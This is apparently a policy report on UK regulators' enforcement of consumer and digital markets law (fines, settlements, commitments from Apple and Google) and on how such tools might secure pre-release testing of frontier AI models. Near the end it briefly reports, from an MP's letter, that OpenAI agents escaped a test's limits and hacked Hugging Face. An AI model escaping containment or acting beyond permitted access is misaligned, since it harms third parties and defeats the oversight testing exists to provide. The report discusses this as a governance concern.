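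If the CMA fines viagogo, it will have shown that it can win a consumer case against a company that does not co-operate, which its settlements cannot show. The CMA's approach also remains largely untested in court, because every company that settled gave up its right to appeal.

### Why were the settled cases fast?

The companies could dispute little once the CMA had screenshots of their checkout pages, because the rules were unusually clear. A business must include every unavoidable charge in the price it shows first, and it must not use a pre-ticked box to sell an optional extra. Neither rule requires the regulator to judge whether a company took reasonable precautions, which Ofcom has to decide about X.

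The CMA could also establish most of the breaches from public evidence, by acting as a customer, though it needed the companies' records to work out refunds and fines. A company that hid its sales figures could have slowed the case without improving its chances of winning.

All the companies had British customers they wanted to keep, even StubHub UK, whose operator, Ticketbis S.L., has a Spanish legal form. Many of the pornography providers that Ofcom fined could block British visitors and carry on elsewhere, but the AA cannot move its driving lessons abroad. Bad publicity also matters more to a well-known brand than to an anonymous website.

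The discount gave companies a reason to settle. Clifford Chance (2026) attributes the quick end of the AA case to settlement, and notes that the reductions are bigger than those traditionally available in competition cases. But a discount gives a company little incentive to settle unless it expects a fine, and the CMA could not impose civil fines for consumer law breaches before April 2025.

A case brought under the old powers, before the new ones took effect, shows the difference. The mattress company Emma Sleep used misleading countdown timers and false claims of high demand, much as Wayfair did. It agreed to stop only in May 2026, when the High Court approved a partial settlement. According to the CMA (2026), the court still had to decide in June whether the company's "was/now" prices broke the law.

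However, a 40% discount for settling might persuade a company with a reasonable defence to admit a breach it could have successfully contested. This risk seems low when a fee was obviously missing, but it would be greater in a case that turned on a difficult judgement. Settling such a case would also leave other companies unsure what the law requires, because no court would have examined the question.

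### Letters and monitoring with AI

In its first year with the power to fine, the CMA sent 157 advisory and warning letters and opened 14 investigations. Most of the letters went out in two batches. On the day it announced the eight pricing cases, the CMA wrote to 100 businesses in 14 sectors about fees and sales tactics, according to its press release. It sent another 54 letters to businesses that publish customer reviews.

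The CMA says 90% of the review businesses, or about 49 companies, then improved their policies. That is far more than it could have investigated in a year. It also says many of the businesses it wrote to in November 2025 quickly stopped adding extras by default. It had not yet fined anyone for a consumer law breach, so the threat of a fine seems to have been enough for many of them.

The CMA reported these results itself, and a better policy does not necessarily mean fewer fake reviews. The CMA still needed formal cases after sending the letters. In March 2026, it opened investigations into five companies, including Autotrader and Just Eat, over reviews. It had made no findings against them by mid-October.

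The fines also may not have persuaded every firm to check its prices. The cases the CMA has opened since April 2026 include one against Red Driving School, a competitor of the AA, as part of its work on complete and accurate pricing. The CMA has not found that Red broke the law. But if Red hid a fee after the AA was fined £4.2 million for doing so, that would suggest the publicity had limited effect even within one small industry.

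The CMA also uses AI to look for breaches. In February 2026, it told businesses to expect this monitoring to continue, according to Gordons' *CMA address direct consumer enforcement 9 months on* (2026). AI is well suited to finding hidden fees because an agent can go through a booking as a customer would, record whether the price rises, and repeat the check on thousands of websites. It could also return after a "24-hour" sale to see whether the price had changed. Officials would still need to check the results, because an agent might mistake an optional extra for a compulsory charge.

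It is unclear how many of the 23 investigations began this way. If AI finds many more breaches, the CMA will have to rely even more on letters and settlements, because its staff cannot run hundreds of contested cases.

### Microsoft and Copilot

In July 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft over changes to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions, which include Word and Excel. Cochrane says the investigation concerns how Microsoft told customers about the changes, which included adding AI features such as its assistant, Copilot. The case was still open in October, and the CMA had made no finding.

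The CMA can decide this case by reading the emails and web pages that Microsoft showed its subscribers and judging whether they were clear and complete. It does not need to test Copilot, so the investigation is more like the pricing cases than a safety test of an AI model.

The possible fine is much larger, however, because a tenth of Microsoft's worldwide turnover would be more than £20 billion. The CMA normally starts its calculation from UK turnover, as it did with Marks Electrical, so any fine would probably be far lower than that. Microsoft can also afford to contest a case for years, and it may not admit a breach in return for a 40% discount if doing so would encourage regulators or customers elsewhere to bring their own claims.

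### Meta's Muse agent

The CMA became involved earlier with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta told the CMA that it planned to launch Muse in the UK, and the two discussed it for several weeks. When Meta launched Muse on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that the company had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers.

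This was much faster than an investigation, and it helped people before they signed up. By contrast, Ofcom opened its case against Meta over Instagram's Instants feature about five months after the launch. But the CMA did not say which terms Meta had changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the discussions achieved.

The CMA did not approve Muse, and consumer law did not require Meta to wait for approval. The discussions the CMA described were mainly about contract terms and consumers' legal rights. The CMA said it would closely review how Muse "is presented and functions in practice" as Meta rolled it out, so much of the scrutiny of the agent's behaviour will come after people start using it.

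Once Muse is in use, the CMA could apply consumer law to how it behaves as well as to its terms. The CMA says suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limitations, and make it easy to control what the agent can access and do. If Meta said that Muse would always ask before spending money, the CMA could test whether it did. It could run some of these tests from an ordinary account, much as Ofcom did with Grok.

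The CMA goes further and says that suppliers must make customers' "safety, security and interests" central to an agent's design. It has not yet brought a case on that basis. Proving an agent's design was unsafe would be much harder than proving a website hid a £3 fee. Meta has also already shown that it will go to court over British regulation.

Muse also falls partly under other regulators. The CMA has worked with Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the data protection regulator to prepare for personal AI agents, and the four sent ministers a joint letter about them on 16 November. They have set up an online form where people can report problems with Muse and similar products. These reports could reveal faults that appear only when an agent has access to someone's real email or bank account, and that officials would struggle to reproduce in a test.

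## How has the CMA used its powers over the largest technology companies?

The CMA's digital markets powers, unlike its consumer law powers, apply only to companies it has designated as having strategic market status. By early December 2026 it had designated Google twice and Apple once. It had imposed three rules on Google's search engine. It had imposed none on either company's mobile business, and had instead accepted voluntary promises about app stores. It does not appear to have investigated a breach or fined anyone under this part of the Act.

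### What is strategic market status?

The CMA can designate only companies with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to its *Introduction to the consultation*. The company must also have substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity, and a position of strategic significance in it. To find that market power is entrenched, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and conclude that the power will probably last. A company can be strategically significant because, for example, many other businesses depend on it to reach their customers.

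An investigation normally has to finish within nine months. A designation lasts five years. It is not a finding of wrongdoing and does not automatically impose any rules on the company.

The CMA has to go through a second process to impose a rule, called a conduct requirement, on a company it has designated. Each requirement must aim at fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and must be of a type listed in the Act. The CMA has to consult the public, consider how consumers would benefit and show that the rule is proportionate. The Act sets no deadline for this process, so the CMA could designate a company and then impose no rules on it for five years.

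If the company breaks a rule, the CMA can open a conduct investigation, which should take no more than six months, and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA can also make a "pro-competition intervention", a stronger remedy that deals with the source of a company's market power and could require it to separate parts of its business. The CMA has not yet used this power on Google or Apple.

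### The three designations and the Microsoft investigation

| Company and activity | Opened | Designation proposed | Designation made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, general search | 14 January 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 10 October 2025 |
| Apple, mobile platform | 23 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Google, mobile platform | 23 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Microsoft, business software | About mid-May 2026 | 16 October 2026 | Decision due by 13 February 2027 |

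The first three investigations took almost all the time allowed. The CMA designated Google in search three days before the deadline, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. It designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms (the operating system, app store and browser) on the last possible day. Apple's and Google's systems run between 90% and 100% of UK smartphones, according to National Technology News' *Apple and Google agree app store commitments with CMA*, so both companies probably expected the CMA to find that they had market power.

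The Microsoft investigation is separate from the CMA's consumer case about Copilot subscriptions. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) explains that it covers products used by more than a million UK businesses and public bodies, and concerns how easily they can combine Microsoft's products with competitors' products or switch supplier. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives the February deadline, which implies that the case opened in May. The CMA cannot impose any rules on Microsoft until it designates the company.

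In July 2025, a CMA inquiry into cloud computing recommended that the regulator prioritise investigations of both Microsoft and Amazon. By the CMA's count in June 2026, it had opened four investigations, none of which concerned Amazon.

### Which rules has the CMA proposed and imposed?

| Company | Measure | Proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Publishers' control over content in AI answers | 28 January 2026 | Imposed 3 June; mostly in force from about 3 December |
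| Google | Fair ranking of search results | 28 January 2026 | Imposed 17 June |
| Google | Portability of search data | 28 January 2026 | Imposed 17 June |
| Google | Choice of search service on Android and Chrome | 28 January 2026, revised 23 September | Undecided |
| Apple and Google | App review, ranking and use of developers' data | 10 February 2026 | Voluntary commitments, final on 1 April |
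| Apple | Developers' access to iPhone and iPad features | 10 February 2026 | Voluntary commitment, final on 1 April |
| Apple and Google | Links from apps to outside payment options | 30 June 2026 | Undecided |
| Apple | Access to the iPhone's contactless chip | 20 October 2026 | Undecided |

The ranking rule requires Google to order its unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and to be open about how it does so. The rule also covers Google's AI search features, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The portability rule requires Google to provide free tools that let people authorise the transfer of their search data to another company.

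The fourth search proposal has proved harder to settle. The CMA wants Google to offer people a choice of search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome. Google argued in its response that the original plan would cause "decision fatigue", and that its own redesigned choice screens would be "far less costly and equally effective". In September the CMA published a revised plan that could list some AI assistants beside ordinary search engines (Business Quarter, *CMA widens Google search choice proposals*, 2026). It was still considering the responses on 5 November (Wraight, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, 2026).

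The two undecided mobile proposals would affect how Apple and Google make money. App developers currently face restrictions on telling customers that they can pay less elsewhere. The CMA's "steering" proposal would let developers direct customers to outside payment options and cap the fees for doing so below current commissions, according to Stanciuc. The contactless proposal is meant to help other companies compete with Apple's digital wallet.

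### The rule on Google's AI search answers

Google's crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to visit a publisher's site for people to find it through Google. Google also uses the pages in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, and in AI Mode, where users can ask a chatbot questions. Publishers said they had too little choice about this use of their pages in AI features, and few can do without appearing in Google's ordinary results.

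Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI while staying in ordinary search. It must not rank publishers lower in those results for opting out. It must also explain how it uses publishers' content, give them figures on how people engage with that content, and take reasonable steps to credit it accurately with clear links.

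The opt-out covers the use of a page for training, in which a model learns from a large body of text; fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for a particular job; and grounding, in which a model looks up the page and bases its answer on it. The CMA added fine-tuning after publishers warned that leaving it out would give Google a way around the rule. It also added a provision against retaliation, in case Google punished publishers in other countries for using the opt-out in the UK.

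Publishers got less of what they wanted on timing and supervision. Some thought six months was too long, since Google could build the controls on existing systems. Google said it could introduce the main controls in six months but would need longer to let publishers opt out page by page, and the CMA gave it nine months for this. Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the opt-out but judged it less proportionate.

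Several also asked for an independent audit at the start. Google objected that this would be inefficient, and the CMA decided not to require one. The CMA will rely instead on an implementation plan and on reports from Google. The reports are due every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied.

This is a weak point in the rule because a publisher can see whether its article appears in an AI Overview, but not whether Google has used the article to fine-tune a model. The CMA accepts that it needs to monitor Google's internal systems to find out. It can demand documents or commission an expert report if it has concerns, but an initial audit would have given it a reliable baseline for judging what Google later tells it.

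### How long did the first rule take?

| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the powers to Google's designation | 10 October 2025 | 282 |
| Designation to proposed rule | 28 January 2026 | 110 |
| Proposed rule to final rule | 3 June 2026 | 126 |
| Final rule to entry into force | About 3 December 2026 | 183 |
| Total | | 701 |

The CMA took 17 months to impose its first rule, and 23 months passed before most of that rule was in force. The page-by-page controls are not due until March 2027. The CMA imposed the ranking and portability rules two weeks after the publisher rule, but either may have taken effect first if its lead-in was shorter.

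Publishers may not have had to wait the full 701 days for a change. In March 2026, seven weeks after the CMA proposed the rule, Google announced it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. It later told the CMA it expected to launch parts of this in June. The timing suggests that the proposal had an effect before the rule was final, though Google might have done this anyway.

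Search also changed while the CMA was developing its rule. On 19 May, two weeks before the final decision, Google announced that it would build AI further into its search engine, including agents that carry out tasks for users. The CMA says its rule will apply to these changes and that it may add further measures. If the CMA needs a new rule and takes as long as it did over this one, the new rule would come into force more than ten months after being proposed.

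The absence of fines is weak evidence that Google is complying, because most of the publisher rule had been in force for only a few days by early December. Even if the CMA had opened a conduct investigation immediately, it would have had until June 2027 to reach a decision.

The CMA had nothing to enforce on mobile platforms. More than 13 months after the designations, the CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform* listed no binding conduct requirement on Apple, and EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026) reported in November that the payments proposal for Google was undecided.

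### What did Apple and Google promise?

App developers depend on Apple and Google to approve their apps and to show them to customers, even when those apps compete with the companies' own. On 10 February 2026 the CMA announced that both companies had offered commitments to review and rank apps fairly, objectively and transparently, and not to discriminate against competitors.

The commitments also cover how the two companies use data they collect from developers. Ashfords' *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms* adds that they include clear complaints processes and protection against retaliation. Apple separately agreed to a process for developers to request access to features of its operating systems. The process doesn't guarantee access, so its value depends on Apple's willingness to agree.

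The CMA asked for views on the commitments and published the final versions on 1 April. It cannot directly enforce them, as Ashfords points out. If Apple or Google broke one, the CMA could propose a conduct requirement on the same subject but could not fine the company for the breach. X's promises to Ofcom on hate and terror content appear to have the same weakness.

### Did the commitments bring quicker change or let the companies set the terms?

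The CMA holds the first view. In its February press release, the CMA called the commitments "immediate" and said they reflected the "pragmatic and flexible design" of the new regime. The dates support its claim about speed:

| | App store commitments | Publisher rule |
|---|---|---|
| Designation to taking effect | 161 days | About 419 days |
| Proposal to taking effect | 50 days | About 309 days |

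Developers had something they could cite by April, whereas a binding rule proposed on the same day and following the publisher rule's schedule would have taken effect in mid-December. The CMA could also work on payments and contactless technology instead of spending most of the year consulting on how Apple and Google review apps.

According to PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook*, however, some competition lawyers argue that the companies received preferential treatment that smaller firms under investigation would not get. PPC Land itself objects that Apple and Google will police themselves through self-reporting and public statements, whereas binding rules could have forced deeper changes to their businesses.

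The law firm Macfarlanes is more measured in *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*. It calls the CMA's first measures a "procedural mixed bag" that arrived after "considerable delay", and says the voluntary commitments were unexpected. The complaint about predictability is fair, because developers who had followed the Act through Parliament could reasonably have expected rules, with a formal route to penalties if the companies broke them.

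The commitments did arrive sooner than rules would have, but that does not show that app review became fairer. To establish that, the CMA would need evidence from developers as well as from the two companies. The CMA would also be slow to respond if Apple broke a commitment. It would have to propose a rule, consult on it and give Apple time to comply, which took more than ten months with the publisher rule. It could then fine Apple only for what the company did after the new rule took effect.

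The critics' comparison slightly overstates the advantage of binding rules, however. Google influenced the publisher rule's timetable and avoided an initial audit, so a company can win concessions in a formal consultation too. But outsiders can see much of the argument, because the CMA published the responses and explained which points it accepted, and the CMA can enforce the resulting rule.

Voluntary commitments seem to have worked for the smaller problems with Apple's and Google's app stores and left the one with the most money at stake to a formal rule. The companies promised fairer app reviews and better complaints processes, which cost them comparatively little. Letting developers avoid their payment systems could cost them a great deal, because their commissions can reach 30% of a sale. Apple has called the steering proposal "highly intrusive" and says it amounts to price regulation,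 according to iClarified's *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation* (2026).

### Pressure from London and Washington

The CMA began using these powers just as ministers were demanding a friendlier approach to business. On 21 January 2025, a week after the CMA opened the Google search case, the government replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Ministers wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth, and in May they set this out in a "strategic steer", a formal statement of priorities that the CMA must consider but need not follow. In it, they asked the CMA to use its digital markets powers proportionately and collaboratively.

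The United States also applied pressure. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In August he made a similar threat against countries with digital taxes or digital markets regulations. All three companies that the CMA has designated or proposed to designate are American, which is hard to avoid because the Act applies only to the largest firms.

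Neither the UK nor the US government stopped the designations. The CMA opened investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms two days after losing its chair, and it designated Google in search about six weeks after Trump's August threat. By then, though, the Act's deadlines left it little room to delay.

The delays came afterwards, when the CMA no longer had a deadline. It had expected to consult on the first mobile rules from autumn 2025, according to its Apple case page, but did not propose one until 30 June 2026. In the meantime, it accepted the voluntary commitments. It described them as pragmatic and flexible, which is close to what ministers had asked for.

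This is consistent with political pressure having made the CMA more cautious, but does not prove it. The CMA was also consulting on four search rules at once, under an Act it had never used, and Apple and Google had good reason to offer modest changes to try to avoid stricter rules. The CMA's decision on app store payments will be more informative, because it will have to choose between a rule that Apple strongly opposes and another compromise.

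## How would these tools work on companies that build frontier AI?

No UK regulator has forced a company to submit a frontier AI model for testing, so any account of how that would go must be inferred from what happened to other kinds of company. Ministers and MPs argued about compulsory testing through the autumn of 2026, but nobody appears to have published a detailed analysis comparing it with Ofcom's and the CMA's recent cases.

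Most frontier AI developers look easier to regulate than the pornography companies that ignored Ofcom, because they are few, well known and rich, and several have offices in London. But a pre-release test has to happen while only the developer has the model, and a fine imposed months later cannot restore that opportunity.

### How do AI developers compare with the companies already regulated?

Perhaps a dozen companies in the world build models at or near the frontier, compared with more than 100,000 companies within Ofcom's remit. A testing body could keep in touch with every frontier developer, and would rarely face the problem Ofcom had with Fapello, whose owner it couldn't identify.

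The table covers six leading developers and adds Alibaba, to show how much Chinese developers differ.

| Developer | UK presence | Published revenue | AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | London office | Over $20 billion a year (annualised, end of 2025) | Yes, voluntary, with an interruption in 2026 |
| Anthropic | London office | Over $30 billion a year (annualised, April 2026) | Yes, voluntary, with an interruption in 2026 |
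| Google DeepMind | Head office in London | About $400 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | Yes, voluntary |
| Meta | London offices | About $200 billion (2025) | Unclear |
| xAI | X's London office; Starlink customers | At least $15 billion (SpaceX, 2025) | Unclear |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | None known | None | None known |
| Alibaba (open-weight and closed) | Cloud data centres in London | About $137 billion (year to March 2025) | None known |

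The revenue figures come from the companies' own results and announcements, except SpaceX's, which comes from press reports. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. "Annualised" means the company multiplied a recent month's or quarter's sales to estimate a full year's.

Six of the seven companies could pay any fine yet imposed under the Online Safety Act out of a few hours' revenue. For OpenAI, a £1.35 million fine is less than an hour's revenue. All except DeepSeek have assets in Britain that a creditor could pursue, such as property, equipment or money owed by customers. In this respect they are more like Virgin Media, which paid its fine, than AVS Group, which did not.

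It is harder to judge how much these companies need the UK market. The UK produces about 3% of the world's output, so a developer whose sales in each country were in proportion to the size of its economy would earn about 3% of its revenue in the UK. Google and Meta also sell advertising in the UK, so they would give up a large business if they left. OpenAI or Anthropic could more easily hold back one model from the UK and keep selling the others.

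The UK may depend more on frontier AI developers than they do on the UK. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the UK has no general-purpose developer of its own and relies on American and Chinese models. The government also uses these models for defence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The government would lose nothing comparable if a driving school or a pornography site left the UK.

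### First invented case: a US developer refuses access

In this hypothetical case, UK law requires developers to give AISI a new model 30 days before release. A US developer with a London office refuses, and releases the model on 22 September 2026. The developer's revenue and release dates are Anthropic's published ones, to keep the sums realistic.

The regulator could easily prove the breach, because AISI would know that it had not received the model. But even simple cases have taken months. The table applies the pace of five real cases to this hypothetical one, counting from the day the model is released.

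| If the case moved as quickly as | Stage reached | Days | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group (Ofcom) | Final decision | 126 | 26 January 2027 |
| The AA driving schools (CMA) | Final decision, breach admitted | 149 | 18 February 2027 |
| Meta's WhatsApp answers (Ofcom) | Final decision, breach admitted | 290 | 9 July 2027 |
| X and Grok (Ofcom) | No provisional notice yet | 324 | 12 August 2027 |
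| Viagogo (CMA) | Provisional notice only | 367 | 24 September 2027 |

Developers release models much faster than Ofcom decides cases. Kelly reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, 70 days apart. If an investigation into a model took as long as Ofcom's fastest pornography case, the developer would probably release at least one more model before the decision, and it might release several if the investigation took as long as the X case.

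A legal challenge could add to the delay. Meta, TikTok and X lost their case over Ofcom's information notices about eight months after receiving them, and a developer with this much revenue could afford to bring a similar case over every model.

The size of the fine would depend heavily on how the regulator calculated it. These estimates assume annual revenue of $30 billion, of which 3%, or $900 million, comes from the UK:

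| Basis for the fine | Amount |
|---|---|
| Legal maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue | $3 billion |
| Euro Car Parks' rate (about 0.75% of turnover) | $225 million |
| Marks Electrical's rate before its discount (about 1% of UK turnover) | $9 million |

The maximum is more than 300 times the lowest estimate, but it would be much smaller if the law based it on revenue from the last complete financial year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue for the whole year must have been lower unless sales had been falling, and a maximum based on that revenue would have been below $900 million. Parliament could avoid this by letting the regulator use revenue from the most recent 12 months.

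The developer might lose less by paying a $9 million fine than by delaying a release for 30 days, because it earns that much in under three hours and a competitor could release first. A daily penalty would put more pressure on it. At the CMA's maximum rate for withheld information, 5% of daily turnover, the developer would owe about $4.1 million a day.

But the developer would earn only about $2.5 million a day in the UK. If withdrawing from Britain ended the penalty, it would save money by leaving, at least until it found a way to comply. A very large penalty could therefore lead the developer to stop offering the model in Britain without AISI getting to test it. The law could reduce this risk by applying to any model that a company develops or sells in the UK, so that a developer with researchers in London would still have to give AISI access after it stopped selling here.

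#### What if Washington forbids the developer to comply?

The developer might also say that its own government had told it to refuse. Something close to this happened in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for models to be held back. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not received the model.

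The US government has also given orders, which are harder to ignore than requests. According to Stan, it blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a ban would cover AISI's British testers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

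A developer given conflicting orders by two governments would probably obey the one that could do it more harm, which for an American company is usually the US government. A British regulator could still fine it. But the CMA cannot fine a company that has a "reasonable excuse" for withholding information, and a foreign legal ban seems a better excuse than suspecting that a letter was fake. If Parliament copied that defence, it would have to decide whether another country's orders counted as a reasonable excuse.

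The dispute over AISI's access ended after 17 days, while Ofcom's fastest pornography case took more than seven times as long. Negotiation was the better tool, but it worked only because the White House was willing to change its position.

#### Could a court stop the release instead?

If the law allowed courts to act before a model's release, a court order would be quicker than a fine. A regulator could show a likely breach as soon as the developer missed the deadline for access, without spending months gathering evidence as Ofcom must to judge X's safety systems. The court could then order the developer, app stores and cloud companies not to offer the model in the UK until AISI had tested it.

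Ofcom has never obtained even an interim order, so nobody knows how long one would take. An order covering only the UK would protect its residents from some risks much better than others. It could stop a British teenager from getting dangerous advice from an AI model, but it would do little to stop a criminal overseas from using the same model to attack a British hospital. The hospital's own security staff would also lose access to the model.

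### Second invented case: a developer publishes a model's weights

In another invented case, a developer with no UK office, staff or paying customers publishes the weights of a powerful model without submitting it for testing. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Within hours, people in many countries have downloaded the model. A week later, AISI finds it gives unusually good help with cyberattacks.

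AISI could at least get access easily. It could download the weights like anyone else, remove the safeguards, and test the model for as long as it wanted. It could use the results to warn hospitals, banks and software companies about what attackers might try. But those organisations would have to prepare while attackers already had the model, which testing before release was meant to prevent.

#### What could a fine achieve?

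If the new law copied Ofcom's penalties, the maximum fine would be £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The regulator might not know a company's revenue, since a private company like DeepSeek does not publish it. The regulator would then have to use an estimate or the £18 million figure.

Collecting a fine would be harder still. Nine companies that were outside the UK or gave no location had paid about £80,000 of the £6.1 million Ofcom had fined them. A Chinese developer without British assets would have as little reason to pay, and a British regulator would need a Chinese court's help to collect. A fine might still deter the developer from opening a London office or signing British customers later. It would have more effect on a company like Alibaba, which already has data centres in the UK.

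#### What could a geoblock achieve?

The developer of an open-weight model could block British visitors from its download page, a step Ofcom would usually accept from a pornography site. A geoblock works there because the company keeps control of the content. On the suicide forum, the protection quickly weakened when a second copy of the site stayed open to British users. Thousands of other people may hold copies of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot make any of them block the UK.

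A licence can also exclude users in a particular place. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Law-abiding users such as banks would take such a term seriously, but criminals would not.

#### What could a court order achieve?

An order against other companies would achieve the most. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so many businesses rent access to the models from cloud companies. A court could order cloud companies in the UK to stop offering a model, download sites to remove it, and search engines to hide links to it. This would probably end most overt commercial use of the model in Britain within a few weeks.

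The order would have to define what counts as the same model. Users can compress the weights, train them further or rename them. Any of these may change the digital fingerprint of the files, so a system that blocked only exact matches would miss the altered copies. File-sharing services face a similar problem with resized abuse images. Ofcom has asked Parliament for orders that it can extend to new copies without returning to court, and an AI regulator would need the same power.

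None of this would remove the model from a private computer or from a cloud company overseas. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. It wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed. For a developer outside Britain's reach, those safeguards would probably depend on an agreement with its government.

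### Where does the comparison break down?

Ofcom and the CMA have mostly punished conduct that anyone could see, but only the developer and anyone it chooses to trust can see an unreleased model. Testers therefore need the developer's help as well as its permission. A developer could provide the model on time but limit how many questions AISI could ask, leave out a tool that customers will have, send an earlier version that performs worse, or be slow to replace a broken connection. Any of these might be an honest mistake, so a regulator would need engineers to establish what had happened, and the developer's engineers would always know more about the system.

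The law would have to define adequate access before anyone could enforce it, and Ofcom's experience suggests this could take a long time. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing online safety codes, because it could not measure a company's response without a code, and that 450 people had joined Ofcom for this work. Rules about AI testing would cover far fewer companies, but several generations of models could appear in 18 months. The rules would have to describe what testers must be able to do, since a list of technical settings would soon be out of date.

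AI developers also have a security reason to limit access to an unreleased model, whereas Euro Car Parks had no comparable reason to keep its documents from the CMA. An unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable possessions, and a thief who copied the weights could use them indefinitely. A developer could reasonably demand strict security at AISI, or insist that the tests take place on its own computers.

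The results may be just as sensitive. When the CMA fined Marks Electrical, it explained publicly how the pre-ticked boxes worked, so other shops could check their own websites. If AISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, publishing the evidence might help someone build one. The regulator would have to withhold some of its reasons, which would make its decisions harder for outsiders to judge and give other developers less guidance.

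A test before release could also come too late. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered that test. The business committee lists weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of models as a separate gap.

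Most of these differences would make enforcement harder, but one would make it easier. Developers have a commercial reason to take part in AISI's tests, which can find faults they want to fix before their customers or attackers discover them. AVS, by contrast, gained nothing from Ofcom's investigation and received a large fine.

### What have ministers and MPs said?

On 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a British law could do little to slow development concentrated in the United States and China. He also warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to the technology it needs for its security.

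The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also said the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, while AISI receives £80 million, or about 1/25,000 as much.

Metreweli and Reynolds could both be right, because independent tests may be valuable even if a British law is a poor way to secure them. Reynolds's argument seems stronger against a law that restricts development than against one that requires a short test. The government prefers an international agreement and still has no timetable for an AI bill. In the meantime it asks for restraint, and in October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control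 its risks (Cabinet Office, 2026).

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were already struggling to agree how far the government's rules should go and which risks they should address.

It has nevertheless sought a narrower power. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company used its model.

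Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose, to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministers often take a wide power and say they intend to use it narrowly. Later regulations would set the details, after consultation with industry. According to Smith, the clause depends on an essential service using the model, so it would fit models already in use better than unreleased ones.

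Parliamentary committees have supported compulsion more strongly than ministers have. The business committee wants statutory access to models, and its chair, Liam Byrne, said companies should not be free "to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and said responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to prevent harm.

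### What have developers and researchers said?

In September 2026, MPs invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing and suggested they might ask whether pre-release testing should be "legally mandatory" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)). Policy executives from all four companies and AISI's director attended on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026)). AISI, which is part of the government, does not appear to have taken its own public position on whether testing should be compulsory.

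Developers have said different things about government control. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that having to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. That summer, Anthropic proposed requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments to "pace the frontier", according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That month Anthropic withheld a model from AISI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's call, because a company can want governments to set common rules and still follow its own government's request when there are none.

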